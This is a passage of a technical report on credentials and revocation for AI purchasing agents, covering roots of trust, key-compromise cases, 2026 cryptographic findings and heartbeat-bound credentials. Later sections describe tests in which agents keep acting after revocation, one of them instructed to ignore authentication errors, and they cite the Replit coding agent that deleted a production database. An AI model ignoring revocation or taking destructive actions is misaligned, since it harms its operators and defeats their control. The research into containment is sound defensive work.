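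Suppliers need to check both whether the user has revoked the agent's credential and whether she has deregistered the agent. The permission checks that Lin and colleagues list include the first but not the second, so a supplier using BAID should add it.

Neither kind of revocation stops an agent from creating another identifier. Sporny and colleagues intend people and organisations to have as many DIDs as they need, so that different services can't easily link their activities. This also lets a banned agent return with a new key and a clean record. If an agent gains *g* before each ban and a replacement identity costs *c*, a ban deters it only when *c* > *g*, so a $1 registration won't deter an agent that can make €1,800 from one fraudulent order.

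The supplier can raise *c* by demanding a credential that is hard to replace, such as a purchasing credential from a known company, which has to approve the new agent and answer for its orders. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest deposits, proof of personhood for reviewers, or validation by trusted hardware in their survey *Web3 × AI Agents*. A deposit large enough to cover the €216,000 that Weber's agent could spend in ten minutes would exclude many honest small firms, so a low spending limit with a smaller deposit is more practical.

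Services also have to enforce the requirement. A post in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread describes a draft standard, ERC-8226, under which a verified principal gives an agent limited, temporary authority. Contracts for regulated tokens would check that authority before each transfer, so an agent with a new identifier and no such authority couldn't move the tokens.

### What would count as adoption

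By 1 September 2026, Shen and colleagues had counted 530,266 ERC-8004 registrations from 321,100 addresses on 16 blockchains. Much of this total may be inflated. On BNB Chain, 264,877 addresses registered about 1.2 agents each, which is consistent with people creating many accounts to collect free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses averaged 33.5 agents each. The reputation registries held 505,567 entries from only 21,872 addresses, and one address had written every entry on the Gnosis blockchain.

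Payments are better evidence of use. Shen and colleagues examined payments on the Base blockchain made through x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for online services. They found 432,913 payments totaling $130,171, with a median of about a tenth of a cent. The number of payments per month fell from 240,098 in March to 1,098 in August. The data cover one implementation on one blockchain, so total use was probably higher.

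The survey also found that only 2 of 560 code repositories referred to the Ethereum standards for programmable accounts, which can give an agent limited, revocable authority. Shen and colleagues conclude that most agents still use a bare key or their operator's own wallet.

To show that the approach works outside cryptocurrency, researchers would need to count ordinary transactions that depended on it. The best evidence would be that suppliers, banks or public agencies regularly accept ledger-based credentials from organisations with which they share no contract or identity provider. Existing certificates work reasonably well between established partners, so a ledger should help most in transactions between strangers. Researchers should also report how many independent operators are involved, how often services refuse revoked agents, and how many of those agents return under new identifiers.

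Progress on standards is weaker evidence. The W3C published its specification for looking up DIDs as a candidate standard in August 2026. PPC Land's *W3C sets September 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1* (2026) reports that every feature needs two independent implementations before final approval. Meeting that requirement would show that different programs can read the same identifier, but not that a distributor would ship goods to a stranger on the basis of that identifier.

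## When the root itself is compromised

Whichever kind of root a supplier accepts, someone may steal its key or find a flaw in it, and recovering from that is harder than revoking an agent. If a thief copies the sub-agent's key, the instrument maker's issuing service can revoke the sub-agent's certificate. If the thief copies the issuing service's key, the company can use its root key to revoke the issuing service. No higher key can revoke the root, and the supplier's software never checks whether it has been revoked.

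A root key can in principle sign its own withdrawal, as the internet's domain name system allows. A verifier can safely obey such a message even if a thief sent it, because a stolen key shouldn't be trusted anyway. But a thief has no reason to send one, an owner who has lost the key can't, and most certificate software wouldn't recognise it. Somebody therefore has to reach every verifier by another route and get it to delete the root. Browser makers do this through software updates, but the instrument maker would probably have to telephone its suppliers.

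### What a thief could do with each key

| Stolen key | What the thief can do | Who can end it | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent's key | Order up to €5,000 of consumables at a time until 31 March | The issuing service, by revoking one certificate | One agent needs a new key |
| Issuing service's key | Invent employees and agents and set their limits | The root, by revoking the issuing service | Every employee and agent needs a new certificate |
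| Root key | Set up a rival issuing service and revoke the real one | Each supplier, by deleting the root | No agent can order until suppliers install a new root |

At one order every five seconds, a thief with the agent's key could place up to €600,000 of orders in ten minutes. A thief with the issuing service's key could do more damage because the supplier knows Anna Weber only through her certificate. The thief can certify a new key in her name and use it to sign a grant for €500,000 an order, bypassing her €5,000 limit. The company can't cancel the false certificates one by one, since it has no record of them. If the issuing service signs its own list of revoked certificates, the thief can also publish a new list that omits the ones the company has just cancelled. The Agent Authenticator design would limit this damage if the supplier had stored the public half of Weber's passkey under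 her account, because a thief posing as Weber would then fail the passkey check.

A thief with the root key can make suppliers turn away the company's real agents and accept false ones. If the company has forty suppliers and it takes fifteen minutes to phone each one, one employee needs ten hours to warn them all. The thief can also phone suppliers and ask them to install a "replacement" root, so suppliers should call the company back on a number they already have.

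### DigiNotar and Microsoft

DigiNotar was a Dutch certification authority that all the major browsers trusted. An attacker entered its network in June 2011 and on 10 July obtained a certificate valid for google.com addresses. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but didn't tell the browser makers or the public. The attacker had tampered with the logs, so DigiNotar didn't know it had issued the Google certificate and didn't revoke it.

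In August somebody used the certificate to intercept Gmail traffic in Iran. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted 531 false certificates and about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered the Google one, nearly all of them Iranian. On 28 August an Iranian user reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of acceptable keys for Google's sites. Browser makers began removing DigiNotar's root the next day, 50 days after the attacker obtained the certificate. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by about a week because Dutch government websites depended on DigiNotar. The company went bankrupt in September.

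A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China obtained a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign logins for consumer accounts. From 15 May 2023 the group used it to forge access tokens for business and government email. The key should not have worked there, but the mail service didn't check which accounts it was valid for. The US Cyber Safety Review Board counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims.

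The State Department, which paid for detailed access logs, alerted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft blocked the forged tokens in business email on 27 June, 43 days after the first intrusion, and finished replacing the key two days later. Microsoft ran both the issuer and the mail service, so it didn't need anyone else to stop trusting the key. But an agent's tokens may have to work at forty suppliers, and each would have to stop trusting its own copy of the issuer's public key.

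Browser makers can now act much faster. According to Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, its system for distributing revocations protected Firefox users within three hours of the disclosure of an incident at the certification authority eMudhra in November 2026. But a fast update can't protect users before an incident is disclosed, and DigiNotar stayed silent for almost six weeks.

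### Weak keys on Estonia's ID cards

In Estonia's 2017 case, nobody had stolen a key. On 30 August, researchers told the authorities that chips in about 760,000 Estonian ID cards had generated weak ones. To make an RSA key, a chip picks two large random primes, *p* and *q*, keeps them secret, and publishes their product *N* = *pq*. An attacker who can factor *N* has the private key. Software from the chip maker Infineon saved time by choosing only primes of the form

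*p* = *kM* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

where *M*, for keys of this size, is the product of the first 126 primes, and the chip chooses *k* and *a* at random. This left far fewer candidates. The researchers could recognise a weak key from its public half alone, and estimated that factoring one would take at most about 140 processor-years, which an attacker could rent for $20,000 to $40,000.

The state's root and issuing keys were sound, so Estonia could use them to certify replacements. It first closed its public directory of certificates to make the public keys harder to collect. Its engineers then wrote an update that made the same chips generate elliptic-curve keys, a type the flaw didn't affect. Cardholders could install the update at home or in a government office. On 3 November, nine weeks after the warning, the government suspended the old certificates, and cardholders had until the end of March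 2018 to update. Close to half a million cards had new certificates by then.

Estonia left vulnerable cards working for nine weeks because cancelling them immediately would have locked people out of public services and banks. The instrument maker would face the same choice if it found that one faulty library had generated the keys for all its agents. It could replace the keys quickly only if it knew which library had generated each one and the hardware already supported a second algorithm.

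### The cryptographic findings of 2026

When an algorithm weakens, an attacker may be able to compute a private key from a public one without breaking into anything. Every key of that type becomes suspect at once, including a spare root that uses the same algorithm.

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed that the discovery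 is new and valid and that it concerns algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

Outside experts suspect P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Google plans for Chrome to stop trusting certification authorities' P-256 signature keys on 15 March 2027, according to *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*. In *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), the cryptographer Alfred Menezes also points to P-256. In the same article, Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, says there is no indication that browser makers believe a practical break exists. Mozilla has no inside information, but it assumes that well-resourced states may now be able to attack at least one widely deployed system. It calls this an "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets.

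If P-256 is affected, many agent credentials are too. SPIRE uses it by default, and Intel's processors use it to sign attestations. In *Where else does P-256 live?*, Hurst (2026) also finds it in passkeys and in 21 of the 24 current roots behind mobile driving licences. The address that agents use to reach Anthropic's models had a P-256 key in its certificate chain, according to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026).

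A state that needed weeks of computing to recover one private key would gain little from an agent's one-hour certificate and far more from a root that suppliers accept for twenty years, so a company should replace its roots and issuing keys first. Chrome's deadline won't force it to, because the rule exempts private authorities that an organisation has itself added to the browser (Hurst, 2026, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*). The December statement doesn't show that anyone can forge an agent's credential today, or that agents without P-256 keys are safe.

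The US National Security Agency (NSA) called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography on 2 December. Its advisory is aimed at US national security systems and their vendors, so it places no duty on a laboratory supplier. Otto (2026) explains in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* describes the advisory's six steps, which include building new certificate authorities and roots, then reissuing certificates and re-signing software. That order suits agents too, because a post-quantum certificate for the purchasing agent adds little protection if an attacker can forge the signature of the authority above it.

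The advice matters most for hardware. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the NSA warns that algorithms in hardware roots "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime". A company buying servers for its agents this winter should ask whether the chip that signs their attestations can change its algorithm, because if it can't, the company may have to replace the machines.

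Google DeepMind's November results concern an older and weaker type of key, 1024-bit RSA. The Russian technology site iXBT describes two of them. If an attacker controls about half or more of the block of data that a key signs, the fixed padding around that data no longer prevents forgery. In a test, this attack took less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to factor the key. The other result cuts the average work of factoring each additional key in a batch to one-thirtieth. Neither result threatens keys of 2048 bits or more, and Mozilla says the web moved to that minimum in 2014. New agents should therefore be unaffected, but a supplier should refuse credentials from older laboratory devices that still sign with a 1024-bit key. Storing the key in a secure chip wouldn't prevent forgery, because the attacker doesn't need the key.

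HAWK was a candidate for an additional post-quantum signature standard. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, experts had reviewed it for over two years when an Anthropic model found a much better attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. Anthropic published the attack on 28 July, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) observes that such an attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports no effect on production systems, so no company had agent credentials to revoke.

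HAWK's failure doesn't break ML-DSA, the signature standard that the NSA requires, but it is a good reason not to assume that any replacement will last. Anthropic's lattice papers of 30 November describe a theoretical quantum attack on mathematics related to ML-DSA. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI call the papers unrelated to the unnamed weaknesses. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, IBM's Vadim Lyubashevsky says that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs against the standard's lowest security level. The papers don't justify delaying a move to ML-DSA, but they are another reason to plan for replacing it later.

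### Protecting the signing key

The cheapest protection against theft is to keep the root key offline. The instrument maker can store it on a disconnected machine in a safe and bring it out a few times a year to certify an issuing service. An attacker who breaks into the network can reach only the issuing key, which the company can revoke with the root key. In an emergency, though, someone has to travel to the safe, and a company that rarely practises this may find that the machine won't start or that nobody remembers the passphrase.

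The issuing key has to stay online because agents can start at any hour. A company can keep it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs data without releasing the key. This stops attackers from copying the key but not from misusing it. DigiNotar had such modules, but the attacker got the company's own servers to request the signatures. A module should therefore enforce its own limits, such as a maximum number of certificates an hour, even if this occasionally delays a legitimate burst of new sub-agents.

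Threshold signing stops a single person or server from using the key alone. For a scheme that needs three of five keyholders, software picks random numbers *a*₁ and *a*₂ and defines

*f*(*x*) = *sk* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*²

using modular arithmetic. Keyholder *i* receives the share *f*(*i*). Any three points determine the curve and hence *f*(0) = *sk*, but two points are consistent with every possible key. Each of three keyholders can use a share to produce part of a signature, and software combines the parts without ever assembling *sk*.

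If a thief has an independent 5% chance of stealing each of five shares, the chance of getting the three needed to sign is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. But if each keyholder has a 20% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, there is a 5.8% chance that fewer than three can sign. The shares also have to be managed separately, because one administrator who maintains all five devices could undo the benefit. Three approvals are practical for a root that signs a few times a year. They would be far too slow for an issuer that certifies a sub-agent every minute, unless the keyholders are servers that sign automatically. In that case, an attacker may be able to mislead all of them with one false request.

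### Noticing a false certificate

A transparency log is a public list of certificates that its operator is supposed only to extend. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash represents the whole list, then signs that hash. Proving that a certificate is in a list of a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Anyone who keeps an earlier signed hash can detect whether the operator has since removed or altered an entry.

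Google's engineers developed these logs for web certificates after the DigiNotar breach, and Chrome now rejects publicly issued certificates without evidence of logging. The supplier could require the same evidence from agents. A thief with the issuing key would then have to log the false certificate for Weber, where the company could see it, or the supplier would refuse the order.

Someone at the company has to compare the log with the company's records, and the thief can place orders until that person acts. Competitors could also use a public log to learn how many agents the company runs and when it starts them. Publishing only a hash of each certificate would hide the agents' names, and the company could still spot an entry it hadn't made. Logging certificates wouldn't have caught Storm-0558, which forged tokens rather than certificates, and it wouldn't reveal orders that a thief signs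 with the purchasing agent's own key.

### Replacing a root

A safe and a secure module can't protect a key if its algorithm is broken, so the company has to replace the key. Cross-signing makes a planned replacement easier. The old root signs a certificate for the new one, so suppliers that haven't installed the new root still accept agents beneath it. This doesn't help after a theft, because the thief can use the old root to sign a certificate for a false successor. Cross-signatures can also keep a bad issuer trusted. Mozilla had to block DigiNotar by name because other trusted authorities had certified some of its issuing keys, and Chrome's P-256 rule covers cross-certificates too.

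For emergencies, the company could prepare a spare root, *pk*₂, and give each supplier only its hash, H(*pk*₂), when the account opens. If the first root fails, the company publishes *pk*₂ and uses the matching private key to sign an instruction to delete the old root. Each supplier checks the new key against the hash it already has. Until *pk*₂ is published, an attacker who can derive private keys from public ones doesn't have the public key needed to attack the spare. The spare should use a different algorithm, which the supplier's software has to support in advance.

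SPIFFE federation could distribute the new root automatically, since the supplier's systems already fetch the company's current keys. Those systems must check that they are connected to the company's server, which SPIFFE allows to identify itself with either an ordinary web certificate or one issued under the company's own root. If the company chose its own root, a thief who had the root's private key and could intercept the connection could supply false replacement keys.

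Public certification authorities are now finding out how well they prepared. Hurst counted 340 P-256 certificates among the roots and intermediates that Chrome trusts, and about 23% of unexpired web certificates depend on them. He argues that an authority needs a second chain from which it can already issue certificates. All the elliptic-curve intermediates at Google's authority used P-256, but it also had RSA chains and made those its default on 3 December, Infobae reports.

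Adding a stronger root gives no protection while suppliers still accept the weak one, because an attacker can still forge signatures under it. The company could instead require two signatures based on different mathematics and ask suppliers to accept an order only if both are valid. If each algorithm had an independent 5% chance of failing during the root's lifetime, the chance that an attacker could forge both signatures would be 0.25%. If suppliers accepted either signature, the risk of forgery would rise to 9.75%. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which assessed Anthropic's lattice papers, encourages such combinations in a statement quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

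Post-quantum signatures are also much larger. To check the pipette-tip order, the supplier needs four public keys and seven signatures (on four certificates, two grants and the order itself). Together these take up about 700 bytes with P-256 and about 43 kilobytes with ML-DSA-87, the version that the NSA requires. The network can easily carry that much, but agents usually send their tokens in the request header, and many web servers reject headers larger than about 8 kilobytes. Suppliers would have to change their software as well as their list of roots.

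The four kinds of root differ most in how quickly somebody can make this change. A company can replace its own keys in days if its suppliers cooperate. People like Weber would have to register new passkeys with each service. Chip makers may be unable to update processors already in use, and Intel reportedly can't fix the flaw behind TEE.fail in its existing chips. A ledger's signature algorithm is part of its rules, so the many independent operators who run it have to agree on a new one. Even then, nobody could change the programs that govern Suzuki's agent.

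## How long a withdrawn identity keeps working

Most revocations happen while the root is sound. Suppose Anna Weber notices at 2 p.m. that the purchasing agent is ordering the wrong goods, and tells the company's issuing service to revoke the agent's credential. The issuing service updates its records at once, but the supplier keeps accepting orders until it learns of the change or the credential expires. The revocation window runs from Weber's decision until the last relying party stops accepting the credential. An agent that places an €1,800 order every five seconds spends €21,600 in each minute of that window.

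### How the supplier finds out

A revocation list is a signed list of cancelled serial numbers that the issuer publishes at intervals. If the company publishes one every hour and the supplier keeps each copy for an hour, the supplier could miss a revocation for almost two hours. For example, it might download the 1 p.m. list at 1.59 and use it until 2.59 without learning of a revocation made at 1.01.

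With an online status check, the supplier asks the issuer's server about one certificate when an order arrives. The signed answer has its own validity period and suppliers often reuse it, so they can also be slow to learn of a withdrawal with this method. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) puts the delay at hours to days for both methods.

Token introspection does the same job for access tokens. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, allows the supplier to reuse answers but warns that a revoked token can keep working while the supplier relies on an old one. The supplier can instead ask every time, but this adds traffic and load on the company's server. Deochake says a revoked token keeps working for 15 to 60 minutes under introspection. That seems too pessimistic, because a typical token expires in that time even if the supplier never asks.

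A status list is more compact. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, 2026) gives each token a position in a long string of bits, and the issuer revokes a token by changing the bits at its position. With one bit each, a million tokens take up 125 kilobytes before compression. With two bits each, the list can also mark a token as suspended, so Weber could pause the agent while she investigates. Because the supplier downloads the whole list, the issuer doesn't learn which agent the supplier is dealing with.

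The list can include a limit on how long a supplier may reuse a copy, but the standard doesn't set a figure. Looker's sample list allows 43,200 seconds, or 12 hours. A company that used this value could owe €15.6 million for orders placed before the supplier checked the list again.

The issuer can also push a message to the supplier as soon as something changes. This can take only seconds, but it works only if the supplier has signed up for the messages and they arrive.

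A token expires without anyone having to send a message. If Weber revokes a one-hour token at a random point in its life, it has half an hour left on average and an hour at worst. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers five-minute tokens, which would cut the worst case for the purchasing agent to €108,000. Every agent would then have to renew its token 12 times an hour and wait for the reply each time. According to the paper, an online check on each use is worth the delay in most cases.

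| Method | Longest delay | Network dependence | If the service is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Time to the next list plus the time the supplier keeps a copy | Supplier downloads each list | Supplier uses its old copy until that expires, then chooses |
| Online status check | Validity period of the last answer | Supplier asks about each certificate | Supplier chooses; web browsers have mostly failed open |
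| Token introspection | Almost none if the supplier always asks; otherwise the reuse time | Supplier asks about each token | Supplier chooses, but can't read some tokens without an answer |
| Status list | Time to publish the change plus the reuse time | Supplier downloads each list | The standard recommends failing closed |
| Pushed signal | Seconds to minutes if the message arrives; otherwise until expiry | Issuer must reach every server that checks tokens | Supplier hears nothing and fails open |
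| Expiry | The token's remaining life | Agent must reach the issuer to renew | Agent can't renew, so access fails closed |

### When the status service doesn't answer

A supplier that can't get a current answer from the status service must either accept the order anyway (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). If it fails open, an attacker can keep a revoked agent working by blocking the supplier's connection to the service. If it fails closed, the same attack can stop every honest agent from ordering.

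Deochake writes that introspection fails open, but this depends on the token. Some tokens are random strings that only the authorisation server can interpret, so a supplier that gets no answer can't tell what the token permits. Others contain signed permissions that the supplier can read for itself, so it may be tempted to skip the check.

The rules for status lists also leave suppliers some discretion over tokens whose status they can't determine. The reviewer Orie Steele asked in January what it would mean to accept such a token, according to the review history of the IETF's *Token Status List (TSL)* (2026). The later text requires suppliers to reject a token whose position lies beyond the end of the list. For other failures, such as a list that the supplier can't validate, it only recommends rejection. The IETF's steering group approved the standard in June.

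Whether the supplier should accept a single order depends on how likely it is that the company has revoked the agent. Suppose that refusing a valid order costs €20 in delay and accepting one from a revoked agent costs €1,800. Refusing is then cheaper if the chance of revocation is above 20 ÷ 1,820, or about 1.1%. The chance is probably far lower on an ordinary day, but an attacker may have caused the outage, so the supplier shouldn't rely on the usual odds. It could reasonably accept small orders for a few minutes based on the agent's last known status, up to a fixed total, and refuse the rest.

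### Pushed signals in practice

Microsoft runs the largest well-documented system of pushed revocation. Its identity service, Entra ID, notifies services such as Exchange and Teams when an administrator disables an account, resets a password or revokes a user's sessions. Microsoft adopted this system after trying shorter token lifetimes, which it found "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes.

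The security company ERNW measured the delays in *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), published on its blog, Insinuator. The testers triggered each kind of event and retried a token every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams mostly refused within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, even after an administrator explicitly revoked the user's sessions. Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to many Microsoft services, took from a few seconds to several minutes after the same event. These figures are only a rough guide because the testers measured each combination just three times.

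In every test, the service immediately refused a token used from a forbidden network address, because it already held the rule and could check the address directly. A supplier can use the same approach by storing Weber's spending limits on its own server, which can then apply them without waiting for a message.

Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. Of the 740 Microsoft resources that the testers could check, 33 supported pushed revocation. Even for those 33, the program requesting a token decides whether to ask for the revocable kind, so an attacker who has stolen a refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens, can ask for the ordinary kind. Other companies have no public way to connect their own services, so the pipette supplier couldn't join. Most of the events also concern human users, though Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026)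 reports that some software identities can now lose access to Graph within minutes.

Weber might also want to narrow the agent's access without ending it. Microsoft says group membership changes can take up to a day to reach the services, so in an emergency she would do better to revoke the agent's sessions and issue a narrower grant.

Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours, compared with a default of one hour, because it expects the messages to arrive. It argues that fewer renewals make the services more resilient, and an outage at the identity service does stop fewer people when their tokens last all day. But a thief whose activity triggers none of the listed events could use a stolen token for up to 28 hours. Insinuator found the longer lifetime at only 7 of the 33 resources. An administrator can restore the shorter lifetime by setting how often users must sign in.

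A revocation message can also be received without taking effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a system with eight gateways, the servers that check an agent's calls to its tools. Two receivers each passed revocation messages on to four of the gateways. The researchers then blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged the revocation and stored it, so the sender had every reason to think the revocation was complete. Its four gateways still accepted all 112 calls they received, out of 225 in total, and each call wrote a file or a database row. This happened in all 30 repetitions on each of two separate installations. When the researchers restored the link, the gateways refused every call.

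The figure of 112 calls depends on how the researchers divided up the traffic, so it doesn't measure how often this fault occurs. In a further test, an AI agent chose its own next steps after the revocation. With the links working, it made 31 calls after the revocation, and the gateways refused them all. With the fault, it made 344, and 145 of them changed files or data.

Liu and colleagues recommend that the issuer treat a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it is refusing the agent and evidence from the tools shows that no further calls got through. Resending messages reduces stale calls but increases traffic. In their simulation of 1,000 gateways with a fifth of the direct messages suppressed, push with an independent repair channel let through fewer than one stale call per gateway, compared with about 51 when gateways periodically read a log. With half the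 messages suppressed, the repair channel still kept stale calls below two per gateway, but it used about 9.5 messages per gateway, above the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set in advance.

### Counting actions instead of seconds

All of these methods limit how long a revoked agent can act, so a faster agent does more damage. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, expresses this as a bound. If an agent performs *v* actions per unit of time and its credential lasts for *L*, the number of unauthorised actions after revocation is

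*D* ≤ *vL*

For the purchasing agent with a one-hour token, the bound is 720 orders, worth about €1.3 million. If the issuer pushes a revocation message that takes time *d* to arrive, the bound falls to *vd*.

Parakhin's alternative is a credential that is good for *n* actions, after which the agent must ask the issuer for another. Suppose the agent has used *k* of them when Weber revokes it. It has *n* − *k* left, and when it asks for more, the issuer refuses. So

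*D* ≤ *n* − *k* ≤ *n*

whatever the agent's speed. A faster agent just runs out sooner. With *n* = 20, the purchasing agent could place at most €36,000 of orders at €1,800 each after Weber revoked it.

Parakhin simulated an agent that performs 100 actions per tick, the simulator's unit of time, and revoked its credential at the start.

| Method | Setting | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Credential lasts 60 ticks | 6,000 |
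| Check on use | Checks 23 ticks apart | 2,400 |
| Immediate push | Message takes 5 ticks | 500 |
| Action limit | *n* = 50 | 50 |

These results follow from the formulas, so they confirm that the simulator works but provide little evidence about real systems. One result also matches its formula less closely than Parakhin claims. The formula for checks on use adds the message delay to the checking interval, which gives a limit of 2,800 with the scenario's five-tick delay. Parakhin gets exactly 2,400 by using a delay of one tick. A supplier that checked before every order would do far better than this row suggests.

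The action limit loses its advantage over expiry when agents act slowly. In a banking scenario with ten agents that each acted about once every two ticks, the action limit allowed 32 unauthorised actions on average, compared with 30 for expiry and 15 for immediate push. A third scenario shows a 184-fold advantage over expiry, but its credentials lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation ran for only 300, so none could expire.

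A limit on the number of actions is not enough for slow agents. A purchasing agent that places one order a day could use a 20-order credential for almost three weeks after Weber revoked it. The credential should therefore also have an expiry time, which gives *D* ≤ min(*n*, *vL*). If *n* is 20 orders and *L* is one hour, the action limit is the tighter bound when the agent's rate *v* exceeds 20 orders an hour.

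Someone also has to count the agent's actions. In Parakhin's simulation, the agent counts its own remaining actions, but a hijacked agent could ignore the count. The supplier can count instead, but as with a spending cap, it sees only its own orders. Forty suppliers that each allow 20 orders would allow 800 in total. The company could divide the 20 orders among separate credentials, one for each supplier. A shared count would also work, but it would require the online check again. Parakhin's bound applies to each capability, meaning each permission held by one agent, so ten sub-agents with their own credentials can do up to ten times the damage.

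Smaller values of *n* are safer but require more renewals. Renewals take up about 2% of the agent's operations at *n* = 50 and about 10% at *n* = 10.

The more serious limitation is that some actions do more harm than others. Parakhin cites the AI coding agent on the Replit platform that deleted a company's production database. Deleting a database can take one command, so a limit of 50 actions wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. Parakhin acknowledges that a hijacked agent could choose its remaining actions to do the most damage, and that revocation can't make it forget records it has already read. For purchases, the company could set the limit in euros. For irreversible actions, requiring a new approval each time (*n* = 1) is safer.

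### A credential that needs a heartbeat

Action limits and online checks both depend on reaching the issuer, but Deochake's design lets the supplier notice a revocation without contacting anyone. It is meant to stop sub-agents that keep working after an operator has shut down the agent that started them. While the parent agent is in good standing, it signs a short message called a heartbeat every few seconds, and its sub-agents must show a recent one whenever they act. When the heartbeats stop, the sub-agents' credentials soon stop working.

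In the purchasing example, the parent is the purchasing agent, with secret key *sk*, and the child is the sub-agent, with identifier *id*.

1. **Keys.** The parent derives a heartbeat key pair (*hsk*, *hpk*) and a separate secret *cdk* from *sk*. From these it computes the child's private key, *ck* = Derive(*cdk*, *id*), and a binding *b* = H(*hpk* ‖ *id*) that ties the child's credential to this parent's heartbeats.
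2. **Heartbeat.** The parent divides time into epochs of length Δ*h* and numbers them, so that at time *t* the epoch is *e* = ⌊*t*/Δ*h*⌋. In each epoch it signs *σ*ₕ = Sign(*hsk*, H(*hpk* ‖ *e*)) and sends the result to its children.
3. **Proof.** The supplier sends the child a random challenge *c*. The child replies with its credential, the heartbeat and its own signature, Sign(*ck*, *c* ‖ *e* ‖ *σ*ₕ).
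4. **Check.** After validating the credential in the usual way, the supplier confirms that the heartbeat is at most *W*ₘₐₓ/Δ*h* epochs old. It then checks the heartbeat's signature, the binding and the child's signature.

For the last step, the supplier needs only a clock and a stored copy of *hpk*. Deochake's published algorithm rejects heartbeats that are too old but doesn't reject ones dated in the future. The supplier has to reject both, as Deochake's test software did.

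The revocation window *W* has the bound

*W* ≤ *W*ₘₐₓ + Δ*h* + *ε*

where *ε* is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the supplier's. Suppose the parent signs every 10 seconds, the supplier accepts heartbeats up to 30 seconds old, and the clocks agree. If the parent signs at 2.00.00 p.m. and the company shuts it down a moment later, that heartbeat belongs to the epoch from 2.00.00 to 2.00.10. The supplier accepts it in that epoch and the next three, until 2.00.40. The window is therefore 40 seconds, long enough for eight orders worth €14,400.

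Deochake calls the 40-second limit a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, but that figure assumes a one-hour token that nobody checks for revocation. The improvement over five-minute certificates is about sevenfold, and the fastest pushed signals are just as quick while the network is up. The advantage is greatest when the supplier is cut off from the issuer, because the 40-second limit still holds.

A heartbeat in effect renews a 40-second credential. One signature renews all the sub-agents at once, so the parent does the same work for ten sub-agents as for ten thousand. But the heartbeats still have to reach the sub-agents, so under this scheme the agent, rather than the supplier, depends on the network.

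### Tests with working agents

Deochake ran five agents based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and then shut down the program that coordinated them. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the agents made 175 more tool calls in the 45 seconds the test lasted, and the tokens would have worked for almost another hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls and stopped after 11.9 seconds, within the 20-second window the settings allowed. The agents were making about four calls a second, so the 48 calls match what *vW* predicts.

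In another test, an agent was told to ignore authentication errors and keep going. An application-level guardrail let it make 20 calls after revocation. Under the heartbeat scheme, all ten of its attempts after the window closed failed, because the check takes place outside the model. For the same reason, GPT-4o-mini's age matters little. A newer model would probably get more done before the window closed, and might look for other credentials, but it couldn't forge a heartbeat.

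The largest test with a hierarchy had 49 agents in four levels: a root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake stopped the root, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds, again within the 20-second limit. The supplier has to check more signatures as the hierarchy gets deeper. Checking took about 6.5 milliseconds per tool call and added only 0.7% to the running time, because the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model.

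In one small test of a three-level hierarchy with a bound of 8 seconds, the lowest agent kept access for 8.16 seconds. Deochake counts this as a pass and doesn't explain the difference. The overrun is harmless in itself, but a company that promises its suppliers a maximum window should allow a margin.

### What the 40 seconds depend on

The bound fails if a thief copies the parent's heartbeat key, because the thief can then sign heartbeats until the company has told every supplier to stop accepting the key. Deochake assumes that secure hardware protects the key, but physical attacks like TEE.fail call that into question.

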